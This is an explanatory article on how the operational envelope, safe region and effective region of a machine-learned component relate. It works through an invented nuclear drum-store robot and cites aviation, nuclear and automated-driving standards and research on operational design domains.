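# Operational, safe and effective regions for a learned component in an autonomous system

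## The three regions and the rule that links them

The operational envelope, the safe region and the effective region are three sets of conditions in a scheme for deciding where an autonomous system with a machine-learned component may operate. The operational envelope contains the conditions that the system will meet in normal use. The safe region contains the conditions in which the system stays safe. The effective region contains the conditions in which specifications and tests show that the learned component performs well enough. The scheme requires the operational envelope to lie inside both of the other regions.

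A learned component of a system gets its behaviour from training on data. To build an image-based obstacle detector, for example, developers collect many thousands of pictures, label the people and objects in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developers do not write rules describing what a person looks like. The rest of the system, including the brakes, the motors and the software that turns a detection into a stop, is usually conventional engineering.

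The scheme in this form appears in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote under contract for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator. Drafts date back to April 2025, and the final version is dated 4 March 2026. The study covers the regions in only a few paragraphs and diagrams, in a chapter on dealing with AI failures. ONR has published the study on its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page, beside a companion route map for regulating AI.

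Adelard's study is commissioned research and is not binding. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published a month later, describes two trial uses of computer vision and states that it is not a formal regulatory position. A commissioned study can hardly have more authority than the regulator's own report. *Regulatory sandboxing* also found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions, so the sector has little operating experience against which to check a scheme like Adelard's.

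### An invented robot and its parameter space

In an invented example, a robot moves drums of radioactive waste around a store at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The lighting varies from 100 lux, about as bright as a corridor, to 500 lux, about as bright as a well-lit office. Workers sometimes enter the store on foot. A camera on the robot feeds a learned detector, which has to detect people and obstacles early enough for the control software to stop the robot or steer it round them.

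A first description of the robot's conditions uses two variables, its speed v and the light level L. Each pair (v, L) is a point. For example, (1.2, 300) means driving at 1.2 m/s in 300 lux. The set of all points is the parameter space, which is a plane when there are two variables. A real application would need more variables, perhaps dust, floor surface or load weight. Each one adds a dimension without changing the definitions.

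A point specifies values only for the chosen variables. A worker standing in the aisle and a worker crouching behind a drum can both occur at (1.2, 300), so a claim that this point is safe must hold for both cases.

### Who draws each region

The operational envelope, O, is in Adelard's definition the normal expected operating environment of the system. The application fixes it, together with the requirements that the application places on the system. In the drum store that makes it the business of the application's owner, the site operator, who knows how fast the drums have to move and what lamps hang from the ceiling. For the robot,

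O = {(v, L) : 0 ≤ v ≤ 1.5 m/s, 100 ≤ L ≤ 500 lux},

a rectangle on the sheet. Automated driving has a close relative of this idea in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which designers specifically intend a system or feature to function.

The safe region, S, is the part of the parameter space in which the system remains safe. A safety analyst derives its boundary from the safety requirements and from hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm and the conditions that lead to it. For the robot, the analyst would ask how far it travels before it stops, what happens to a drum under hard braking, and how badly a collision at a given speed would injure someone. If the system leaves S, Adelard expects something to detect this, such as a monitor that raises an alarm for an operator.

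The supplier defines the effective region, E. It is the part of the parameter space in which the supplier knows, from specifications and testing, that the system behaves effectively. If the supplier never tested the detector below a certain light level and has no other evidence about its performance there, everything below that level lies outside E, even if the detector would work well there. More testing can enlarge E without any change to the detector.

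Adelard explicitly names only one party in this division of labour, the supplier or manufacturer. The roles of owner and analyst follow from the material that Adelard cites as the basis for O and S. The division matters because the parties may have little contact. A supplier can test a detector thoroughly without visiting the store, and a site operator can order a robot without knowing which light levels the test pictures covered.

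Adelard draws all three regions for what it calls an AI-modulated system, meaning the learned component and the equipment, people and procedures around it. It does so because, according to its website, nobody can fully understand the behaviour and risks of AI by analysing algorithms in isolation. For the drum robot, S is a property of the whole machine, since mass and brakes affect it as much as the camera does. E depends most on the detector, because its performance is the hardest to establish.

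### The containment rule

Adelard's rule is that the operational envelope should be a subset of both the safe and the effective region. In symbols,

O ⊆ S ∩ E,

where S ∩ E is the overlap of the two regions and ⊆ means "lies wholly inside". Put another way, every point of O has to belong to S and also to E. A single point of O that lies outside either one breaks the rule.

O does not have to fill the overlap between S and E, and the part left over acts as a margin. Suppose a new lamp raises the light in one aisle to 600 lux, which is outside O but still inside both S and E. The robot has left its operational envelope, but Adelard expects a robust system to keep working in such a case, and it may return to the envelope without intervention. Intervention becomes necessary when the system loses either safety or effectiveness.

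Making O very small also satisfies the rule, but trivially. An empty envelope lies inside every region, so a robot that never operates would pass. The check is meaningful only if O is based on the job the robot has to do. An owner may later narrow O, by driving the robot more slowly or adding lamps, but this changes the job, and somebody then has to ask whether the new job is still worth using a robot for.

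Leaving O aside for a moment, a point can stand in four relations to S and E:

| In S? | In E? | Instance from the drum store |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | At 1 m/s in 300 lux the detector picks out a worker far down the aisle, and the robot stops with room to spare. |
| Yes | No | The lamps fail and the robot creeps along at 0.1 m/s. The detector misses nearly everything, but a contact bumper halts the robot at a touch too light to hurt anyone. |
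| No | Yes | At 4 m/s in bright light the detector finds the worker every time, but the loaded robot cannot stop in the distance that remains. |
| No | No | At 4 m/s in the dark the detector misses the worker, and the robot could not have stopped anyway. |

The last three instances all lie outside the robot's operational envelope, so none of them breaks the rule. No one at the site plans to drive the robot at 4 m/s or use it in the dark. The same combinations would be a problem inside O.

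Suppose that near 100 lux the detector mistakes shadows for people, and the robot halts every few metres. Nobody gets hurt, but the robot moves hardly any drums, so the system is safe but ineffective there. Or suppose that a full stop from 1.5 m/s throws the drum off its cradle. The system can then be unsafe even if every detection is correct, because correctly stopping for a person causes a spill. In a third case, glare at 500 lux hides workers in reflective jackets from the detector, and a bumper would not protect them at 1.5 m/s. Here the system is unsafe because it is ineffective.

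### Why a safe system can be useless

A robot that never moves is safe at every light level, but it is never useful. Adelard applies much the same argument to systems that engineers might really build. Some designs stay safe whatever the learned component outputs. For example, conventional software can cap a control value, or a physical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far. If every output within those bounds is harmless, no error of the component can create an immediate hazard, so S does not depend on the component's performance.

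Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same bounds would be equally safe. UK law requires operators to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In Adelard's view, harmless outputs alone do not meet this test, and the operator must also show that using AI is preferable to the conventional alternatives. That requires evidence about E, showing that the component does its job.

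Adelard expects that in most systems, unlike these, wrong behaviour by the AI will lead to plausible hazards. Calling a point safe could then mean either that the robot is safe there whatever the detector does, as it is when it moves slowly behind its bumper, or that it is safe there *provided* the detector reports a person at a certain distance. Adelard's short definition of S does not specify which. On the second reading, a point inside S but outside E has not been shown to be safe, because there is no evidence that the detector will meet the condition.

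The ambiguity matters little inside the operational envelope, because the rule requires the robot to be in both regions and being in E supplies the missing evidence. It matters more at the edges, for example when the lamps dim until the robot leaves E. An operator relying on the unconditional reading can then let it return home slowly, but one who has only the conditional reading should stop it.

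The designer also faces a trade-off between the two regions. Tight limits on what a system may do make it much easier to monitor, as Adelard notes, but they remove some of the benefit that justified using AI. A speed limit of 0.1 m/s everywhere would greatly simplify the hazard analysis of the drum store, but travelling down a 30-metre aisle would then take five minutes.

### Older relatives in aviation and nuclear power

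Engineers drew nested regions like these long before they used learned components. *Proposed MIL Standard and Handbook* (Hoh, Mitchell and colleagues, 1982) sets out three flight envelopes for US military aircraft, a structure carried over from earlier specifications. Each envelope is a region in speed, altitude and load factor, which is roughly the aircraft's lift divided by its weight.

- The operational flight envelope covers the conditions in which the aircraft must be able to fly to accomplish its missions.
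- The service flight envelope comes from the limits of the aircraft as distinct from the needs of the mission, and its boundary coincides with the operational one or lies outside it.
- The permissible flight envelope takes in every region where flight is both allowable and possible and which the aircraft can safely encounter.

British practice followed the same pattern. The Ministry of Defence leaflet *General Requirements and Definitions Flight Envelopes* (MODUK, 1999) allows separate operational envelopes for terrain following, cruising and weapon delivery, with a service envelope around them. A robot that drives both loaded and empty might likewise need a separate operational envelope for each condition.

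Adelard's scheme resembles flight envelopes most closely in separating mission needs from aircraft limits. Flight envelopes are nested, with the operational envelope inside the service envelope and the service envelope inside the permissible one. In Adelard's scheme, the safe region S and the effective region E overlap, but neither has to contain the other, so the containment rule needs their intersection.

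Aviation also provides an early example of O being larger than planned. The A-10 ground-attack aircraft appeared to meet the flying-qualities requirements for its role, and it earned the top rating in flight tests that used straight-in approaches. But its handling proved unsatisfactory in realistic attack runs, where pilots used roll rates above 90 degrees per second and pulls of about 4.5 g. The original plan had assumed gentler tactics.

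Nuclear plants have a one-dimensional version. *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2022 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), treats safety limits as the ultimate boundary of safe conditions and places the limits for normal operation inside them. It uses the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel as an example. Operators monitor the temperature of the coolant, which the plant's safety analysis relates to that of the cladding. The thresholds above the range of steady operation are, in rising order, an alarm setting, the limit for normal operation, the setting at which a safety system acts automatically, and the safety limit, beyond which significant amounts of radioactive substances might escape from the fuel.

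The gaps between these levels allow for ordinary fluctuation, the time an operator needs to respond to an alarm, and the delay between a safety system's trigger and its effect. The IAEA also recommends defining limits by directly measurable values where possible, and wording them so that it is clear whether a breach has occurred. Speed and light level are suitable because a wheel sensor and a light meter can measure them, unlike "images that the detector can handle".

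### What a learned component changes

In the reactor example, engineers can analyse how the cladding responds to coolant temperature, so they can predict what it will do at temperatures they have never tried. Similarly, a brake designer picks the mass, the pads and the top speed, calculates the stopping distance, and then runs tests to confirm the calculation. In both cases, people choose the region of good behaviour first and build the equipment to fit it.

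Nobody can do this for the detector. Adelard explains that the written requirement for a learned component tends to be as general as "identify humans within an image", so the training data serves as the actual specification. The data and the requirement are likely to differ somewhere. For example, if few of the training images show people in white protective suits, the detector may have learned little about them, although every engineer on the project would have counted them as people. The detector also lacks the chain of design documents that lets a reviewer trace intention through to behaviour in conventional software. The supplier therefore has to train the detector before finding out where it works.

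This makes E different from the flight envelopes and the reactor limits. Its edge need not follow any variable that the engineers chose. Adelard warns that good performance is not guaranteed even inside E, because learned models can behave irregularly between tested cases. Repairs are also hard to contain, because a change to the training data or the model affects behaviour across all inputs, including those the component already handled correctly. A detector that improves in dim light may therefore get worse in other conditions, whereas correcting a fault in the drum robot's headlights does not change the stopping distance of its brakes.

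Adelard names two difficulties with the containment rule. The owner may not have fully defined the operational envelope, as with the A-10, or it may be impossible to determine whether the effective region covers all of that envelope. Any part of O that nobody has shown to lie in E is a coverage gap, whether the component failed its tests there or was never tested there.

The supplier has to argue from the cases it tested to the ones it did not, and the size of E depends on how far beyond the tested cases that argument extends. Confining the system to inputs on which the component has already passed a test would close every gap, but Adelard objects that much of the value of AI lies in its ability to extrapolate from existing data. No camera image from the drum store will exactly repeat a test image, so a detector under that restriction would never be allowed to run.

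## Choosing the parameters and drawing the operational envelope

The owner of the application must write down the operational envelope O before anyone can check that it lies inside the safe and effective regions. The owner first chooses the variables that form the axes of the parameter space, with help from the supplier and a safety analyst. The owner then marks the part of that space in which the job takes place and estimates how often each part of it occurs. A missing axis distorts all three regions because they share the same space, whereas a wrong limit affects only O and is fairly easy to correct.

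### Candidate variables from driving standards

Automated driving has well-developed lists of candidate variables. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the ODD in its standard J3016. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, quote this definition, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and features of the road or traffic that have to be present or absent. ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, sets out a hierarchy of attributes in its standard ISO 34503:

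- Scenery elements are the fixed surroundings, such as junctions and the drivable area with its surface, edges and signs.
- Environmental conditions include weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

In the drum store, scenery would include the floor surface and the aisle width. The environmental conditions are the light level, dust and the robot's radio link. The dynamic elements are the workers on foot and the robot, with its speed and load.

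A team that copies only these headings could leave out equipment failures, because ISO covers the inside of the vehicle in an informative annex. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts parameters into environmental, operational and system-health groups. The health parameters specify whether the system must work only when everything is in order, or also with worn parts, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

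Osborne and Hawkins collected six published definitions of ODD that do not agree in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. One includes everything that an automotive system can be exposed to on the road, which is close to O. Another is the domain over which an automated vehicle can operate safely, which is closer to S. Two engineers can therefore agree that a robot stays within its ODD but mean different regions.

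ISO uses "ODD" for a specification of the driving system and "target operational domain" for the real conditions where the system will be deployed. O corresponds to the target domain. ISO remarks that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, but also that the ODD of any system operating there can generally be expected to contain the target domain. These remarks are consistent if the first describes what tends to happen and the second what ought to hold. ISO adds that the target domain can be viewed as a requirement for the ODD to meet, which is a containment rule much like Adelard's.

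Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using ODDs for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model without a defined operational envelope, because the model has too many possible applications, and therefore too many risks. Even the drum robot, which has one job in one building, has surroundings that an analyst could describe in endless detail.

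### Letting tasks and hazards decide the detail

Osborne and Hawkins, of the University of York, use three linked elements to describe the context in which a system operates safely. The operational domain model contains the things the system may have to interact with safely. The autonomous capabilities are what the system can sense, understand, decide and do by itself. The operating scenarios are the actions and events through which it does its job.

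Their example is a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the shuttle's front lidar, a laser range sensor, fails, the danger depends on what the shuttle will be doing, what is around it, and whether it might be going through a junction or over a pedestrian crossing. A variable should therefore have an axis only if it changes the outcome of some scenario, given what the system can do.

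Osborne and Hawkins prefer to start with a coarse model containing little more than "moving objects" and "static objects", and to add detail when a safety analysis shows a need for it. They considered listing every conceivable object with its dimensions, colour and texture, but rejected the idea because such a list can lead to an over-engineered design and most of its entries may have no effect on safety.

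Moisture from rain or a spill, for example, can make the floor slippery or obscure a camera lens. Which of these matters depends on the tyres and the camera, so the analyst should wait until the designers have chosen them before settling on a parameter. Even then, the analyst should choose loss of friction or an obscured lens as the variable to monitor, because reliable technology can detect both, while no comparable technology can forecast rain at an exact spot.

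The York team tried this approach on a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Their first domain model contained only zones, rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors. A hazard analysis then identified three objects that the available sensors might fail to detect: a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. In laboratory tests that varied the brightness, angle and colour temperature of the light, no single sensor detected all three objects in every condition. The team added values for these properties of light to the model, taking them from the building's detailed design.

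Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have demonstrated the method in only one application. The method also has a weakness that more applications would not fix. A coarse model gains detail only where the analyst asks the right question, so it omits any condition that nobody associates with a hazard.

The remaining candidate parameters must affect harm or performance and be measurable in use. Adelard's study for ONR gives image lighting as an example of a condition that is hard to measure. An object detector may be suitable only for pictures taken in certain light, but deciding automatically whether a picture qualifies is much harder than checking a number against a bound, and may be infeasible with current technology. Adelard suggests a narrower ODD that a monitor can check. Another option is to change the surroundings, for example by adding lamps, so that the lighting condition always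 holds.

For the drum robot, the team might decide as follows.

| Candidate | Possible effect | Means of measurement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stopping distance and severity of a collision | Wheel sensor | Use as an axis |
| Light level | Performance of the detector | Light meter on the robot | Use as an axis |
| Load | Stopping distance | Weighing cell in the cradle | Assume the heaviest drum throughout |
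| Dust | Haze in the picture | Dust sensor in the ventilation | Stop work when the dust alarm sounds |
| Workers' clothing | Performance of the detector | None on the robot | Allow two outfits on site and test both |
| Colour of the drums | None found | Camera | Drop |

Load, dust and clothing matter, but site rules keep them fixed, so the envelope has no axes for them. This works only while someone enforces those rules. The table omits the state of the floor because the store is indoors and nobody on the team thought of it.

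### Limits, excluded combinations and failed lamps

The site operator now sets limits for speed and light. The first description of O, a rectangle with speeds up to 1.5 m/s and light from 100 to 500 lux, is too large in one corner and too small along one side.

The corner with high speed and dim light does not belong in the envelope. Light falls below 200 lux only in some old, narrow aisles where the site limits speed to 1.0 m/s, so the robot never drives at 1.5 m/s in 100 lux. If the operator leaves this corner in, the supplier has to show that the detector works in conditions that never occur in operation. If the detector fails there, the containment check fails unnecessarily.

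Boxes of independent ranges become less accurate as the number of variables grows. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, a ball fills 52% of the cube around it, and the equivalent figure in ten dimensions is about 0.25%. If the real conditions of use form a rounded cloud, a box with ten ranges consists almost entirely of conditions that never occur. ISO therefore provides for exclusions and conditional statements as well as inclusions. For example, the operator could write that speeds above 1.0 m/s are included only if the light level is at least 200 lux.

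The rectangle is too small because lamps fail. Suppose the store has 40 lamps that burn day and night, each lasting about 20,000 hours. On average, one will fail every 500 hours, or about every three weeks, and the light on the floor beneath it may drop to 40 lux until someone replaces the lamp. Adelard's envelope covers *normal* conditions, while Kaakai and colleagues define the corresponding domain by all *foreseeable* ones. A lamp failure every three weeks should count under either definition. The operator decides that the robot must keep working under a failed lamp, but at no more than 0.5 m/s.

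A failure of the whole lighting circuit, by contrast, might happen once in several years, and no drum has to move while the store is dark, so the operator leaves this failure out of O. The robot need not do its job during such a failure, but it must still act safely.

With both corrections, the envelope consists of three strips:

- v ≤ 1.5 m/s for 200 ≤ L ≤ 500 lux,
- v ≤ 1.0 m/s for 100 ≤ L < 200 lux,
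- v ≤ 0.5 m/s for 40 ≤ L < 100 lux.

Osborne and Hawkins use a similar device, which they call a reduced operational domain model, to describe conditions in which the system can continue under restrictions, such as a lower top speed. Their analysis also shows why analysts have to consider failures in combination. In their example, a light level of 11 lux or less together with a lighting failure could become unsafe if the infrared camera also failed, because the robot would then be effectively blind. The analyst therefore has to treat the states of the camera and lamps as variables alongside the light level.

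### An aircraft's takeoff envelope

Kaakai and colleagues show what happens to an envelope when engineers assign parts of it to a learned component. They plot a notional flight envelope for the whole aircraft by altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound. The envelope is an irregular hexagon, and they assign the takeoff part at the bottom to a component made up of a learned model and the processing before and after it.

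| Domain | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

These are outer limits, since each domain is a pentagon and not a full rectangle. The model's domain stops at sea level because there is too little takeoff data from lower altitudes to train the model. The rest of the component has to detect inputs from below sea level and keep them from reaching the model.

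The difference between the specified and operated domains comes from cargo aircraft, which are heavier and can often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Perhaps the designers meant to exclude them. If not, a requirement is missing, and the engineers will discover this only when cargo aircraft fly with the component. The A-10 had the same problem with its attack runs. A containment check against the specified domain would pass without covering the strip between Mach 0.4 and 0.5.

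Kaakai and colleagues also classify data points by their position relative to a domain. Points well inside it are nominal. The other classes have equivalents in the drum store:

| Class | Meaning | Takeoff example | Drum-store example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model | 1.5 m/s in 300 lux |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, inside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft, for the component | 1.5 m/s in 500 lux |
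| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, but the combination does not belong | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways | 1.5 m/s in 40 lux |
| Outlier | The point lies outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | 1 m/s in 3,000 lux, beside an open loading door |
| Inlier | A data error moves an outside point inside | 20,000 ft becomes 2,000 ft through a scaling error | A meter set to foot-candles shows 279, and the software records 279 lux |
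| Novelty | The point is inside only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | 1 m/s in 400 lux on a wet floor |

The formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, so every edge case would also count as a corner case. The examples have two parameters at their limits, and the table uses two as well.

A point's class depends on which domain is considered. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is a corner case for the component but an outlier for the model. Outliers are the easiest to handle because a sensor reading can show that the aircraft has left the domain. Inliers and novelties look like nominal data. In the novelty example, the specification includes only altitude and Mach number and omits air temperature, so the model gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225. Checking altitude and Mach number cannot detect this.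 Kaakai and colleagues conclude that engineers have to look for missing parameters during development, although a check on the output may catch some of the consequences later. They also note that aviation standards do not yet include a rigorous process for developing and validating such a domain.

### How often each condition occurs

The three strips of the drum robot's envelope show where the robot may work, and the operational profile gives the share of its time that it spends in each. If a replacement takes a day, one lamp or another is out of service for about 24 of every 500 hours. The robot is under that lamp about one fortieth of the time, so the failed-lamp strip accounts for roughly 0.1% of operation, or two and a half hours in a year of 2,000 working hours. Suppose that the narrow aisles account for 9.9% and the bright part of the store for 90%.

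Any average depends on the profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both testers worked correctly, but a customer in Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, would see an accuracy of 90.7%.

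An envelope with many variables has too many combinations for anyone to assign each one a probability by hand. Wiesbrock's method starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, which divides the ODD into classes. The modeller specifies how often each value occurs on its own and adds rules for how the variables depend on each other. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that keeps the individual frequencies and follows the rules as closely as possible.

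Suppose that it snows in 5% of all hours and that 30% of all hours are cold. If snow and temperature were independent, 3.5% of all hours would be warm with snow. Given the rule that it snows only when it is cold, the algorithm moves all the snow into the cold hours. Then 5% of all hours are cold with snow, 25% are cold without snow, and 70% are warm without snow. The total shares of snowy and cold hours stay the same.

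The algorithm handles looser relationships in a similar way. Let F(t) be a typical temperature at time of day t. Among all joint distributions with the right individual frequencies, the algorithm finds the one with the smallest average distance between the actual temperature T and F(t). The modeller can then add noise, since real temperatures do not follow the curve exactly.

Wiesbrock's main example is automatic train operation. The model covers weather, track layouts of three to seven sections, signals, road crossings, stations and woods. Abstract scenes are drawn at random from the model, and software makes them concrete by giving them specific lengths and speeds. The AI-LOK research project used such scenes as prototypes for testing an object detector in railway simulators.

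The example shows that such a model can be built, but the model is deliberately crude. Trains and cars move at constant speed, drivers do not slow down near crossings, and many of the distributions are uniform. Wiesbrock argues, citing earlier experiments, that even a rough statistical model gives better test results than choosing combinations systematically without regard to frequency. This argument is plausible for estimating average performance but less helpful for the containment rule, which applies to every point of O, however rare.

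The drum robot shows the difference. Suppose that the detector misses 1 worker in 1,000 in the bright part of the store, 1 in 200 in the narrow aisles and 1 in 5 under a failed lamp. If workers appear in proportion to the robot's hours, the average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.099 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0016,

or about 1 in 630. A requirement of at most 1 miss in 500 would be met on average, even though the detector is nearly useless under a failed lamp. A random sample of 1,000 test situations drawn from the profile would contain about one from that strip, so the testers might never notice.

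Wiesbrock illustrates the same problem with a detector for people on a railway track. The detector misses light-skinned people in 1 of 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people in 1 of 50 million. With equal numbers of both, the average just about meets a limit of 1 in 100 million, but the detector exceeds the limit for dark-skinned people. Wiesbrock proposes imposing the limit on each group separately and drawing test cases from the profile within that group. The site operator can do the same with the strips of O, using the profile to distribute tests within a strip and to estimate total risk, but deciding containment separately for each strip.

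### Drawing the region from recorded data

The site operator drew the envelope from knowledge of the building. For more complex systems, experts may know the range of each variable but not how the variables depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) constructs an ODD from recorded operating conditions instead.

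Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, places a smooth bump on each recorded point. At a point x, the bump around the recorded point x_i has the height

α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i)),

which is 1 at x_i and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ_i sets the width of the bump in each direction. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. The formula

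α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) (1 − α_2(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

combines all N bumps into one score between 0 and 1. If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point and the others are negligible, the score there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The point belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold.

The user decides what share of genuine operating conditions the method may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and the method uses some of the records set aside at the start to set the threshold accordingly. If the user also knows of points outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby bumps until the score at each of these points is low enough.

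Christensen and colleagues compared the result with the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the data. Unlike a box, a hull allows for some dependence between variables, but it fills in every hollow and hole. On a banana-shaped test region, the new method's overlap with the true region was 0.775, against 0.338 for the hull, where 1 is a perfect match. On a ring-shaped region, the hull scored slightly higher, at 0.898 against 0.892, but it covered the hole in the middle, while the new method's errors formed a thin band along the edges.

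They also tried the method on simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test points it accepted belonged to the known ODD. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusion, it accepted only 59% of the points in the vertical ODD and 46% in the horizontal one. The 10% applies to conditions like the recorded ones, and the records did not cover large parts of either ODD. In a separate test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical data. The hull still accepted 55% of the points in this region, while the new method accepted 4%. That fell to about 0.6% when the researchers gave the method the removed points as counterexamples.

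The method is less reliable when data are sparse. In a five-dimensional test with few points, the default bump widths and a fixed threshold gave an overlap with the true region of at most 0.03. Narrower bumps raised the overlap to as much as 0.59. The researchers have not tested the method with mislabelled records, or under operating conditions that differ from those during data collection.

They also stress that the region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Suppose people drive forklift trucks in the drum store today, and the operator builds O from a year of their speed and light readings. The region will include the speeds of a driver who ignored the limit, and it will omit the light levels under any failed lamp that nobody drove under. The data are useful for checking what the operator believes about the store, and similar data could have revealed the cargo takeoffs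 above Mach 0.4, but data cannot determine what the robot's job should be.

### The model's own domain

Ryan and McDermid object to describing a domain in human terms and then relying on that description for training and testing. People think in terms of roads, weather and other drivers, but a learned model works on arrays of numbers. In their view, the model's actual domain is therefore fundamentally different from the one its developers wrote down. Refining the written description may fill a few more gaps, but it can also create false confidence.

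The image detector YOLO v5 mistook street art on a building for a bus. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's software had repeatedly reclassified her, losing the information about her path each time.

The objection to drawing E along the same axes as O is strong, because a detector's failures need not follow those axes. No limit on speed or light would have kept the painted bus out of the domain. Ryan and McDermid add that the conditions people find difficult, such as fog and rain, may not be the ones that are difficult for the model, so a list of axes based on human experience can include some that don't matter and omit others that do.

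It does not count against a human description of O. The envelope covers the conditions the system will meet on the job, and the lamps in the drum store give 100 lux regardless of how the detector responds to that light. The Tempe crash is weaker evidence than the painted bus, because a person pushing a bicycle across a road is easy to describe in ordinary words, and a more complete human list might have led developers to test for it.

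Ryan and McDermid keep the human description of the operating domain as the starting point for the design. They propose that developers examine the trained model to find out where it actually works, compare the result with that description, and include any gaps in the safety analysis. Developers would retrain the model only if a gap is serious and no other remedy would be more effective. This would be difficult because someone has to translate the model's internal representation into real-world conditions that an analyst can use, and each retraining may change where the model works. Ryan and McDermid write that they are unsure how feasible the proposal is.

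Developers can already do a modest version of this by collecting the detector's failures in tests, looking for what they have in common, and adding an axis if the common factor is measurable. The choice of axes then depends on the model's behaviour as well as on human expectations, although this method does not reveal the model's whole domain.

### A wet floor in the drum store

The drum-store team chose its axes without thinking of the floor. Suppose that cleaners wash it once a week, and that the lamps then produce bright reflections in which the detector loses people's legs and feet. The supplier measures how often the detector finds a worker in time:

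| Light level | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 lux | 99.5% | 99% |
| 200–350 lux | 99.9% | 96% |
| 350–500 lux | 99.9% | 80% |

Without an axis for whether the floor is wet, the supplier sees only one figure for each light level. If all the tests were on a dry floor, the map shows 99.9% for the brightest part of the store, but the true figure is 80% during the few hours each week when the floor is wet. If one test in twenty happened to be on a wet floor, the map shows 98.9%, which is wrong for both wet and dry floors.

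The second map is also misleading about the cause, because it makes bright light look worse than dim light. The site might therefore turn the lamps down, which would reduce the glare on cleaning days but make the detector slightly worse for the rest of the week. Water also lengthens the robot's stopping distance, which moves the boundary of the safe region. The two existing axes therefore no longer determine whether a point such as (1.0, 400) belongs to S or to E, and more tests along them will not change that.

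Wiesbrock's criterion could expose the problem. The modeller should keep dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples in it. If the detector scores 99.9% on Monday and 80% on Friday at the same speed and light level, something not on the map must have changed. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could refine classes this way systematically. The method can also work only if some tests take place on cleaning day.

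After finding the cause, the team has to decide what to measure. Following Osborne and Hawkins, it should look for the precise variables of interest, which are glare in the camera image and grip under the wheels. A coat of varnish could produce the same glare on a dry floor, and fine dust could reduce grip without any glare. Two more axes would cover all these cases but also multiply the number of conditions to test.

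The site operator chooses a cheaper solution and parks the robot after each wash until the floor is dry. The envelope keeps its three strips but now also requires a dry, unvarnished floor, and the robot loses a few hours of work a week. The cleaning schedule does not cover a leaking pipe, so the robot still needs a way to detect unexpected water.

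## Deriving the safe region from hazard analysis

The safety analyst draws the boundary of the safe region S by working from harms to limits on the axes. The analyst lists the harms that the system could cause, finds the situations that lead to each one, works out the learned component's part in them, and turns each hazard into a limit on something measurable, such as speed. If S₁ to Sₙ are the regions that the separate hazards allow, then

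S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

Adding a hazard to the list can shrink S but never enlarge it. An analyst who overlooks a hazard may therefore draw S too large.

### From harms to hazardous scenarios

The drum robot could strike a worker, drop a drum and spill its contents, or block a worker's way out. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) gives a format for hazardous scenarios that the analyst can use to find the situations that lead to such harms. Each scenario states what the system is doing, what its surroundings are like, and what it decides. For example, the robot is driving down an aisle, a worker is standing in its path, and the robot continues at the same speed. The scenario leaves out what the detector reported, because the detector could have missed the worker or the control software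 could have ignored a correct report.

For each available decision, the analyst then compares the real situation with the system's representation of it. In the York example, a robot meets an object in its path. If the robot has not detected the object, driving on causes a collision, and driving on more slowly causes a milder one. The example also lists stopping as a possible hazard, even after a correct detection, because a stationary robot can obstruct others. In the drum store, it could block the only way out of an aisle.

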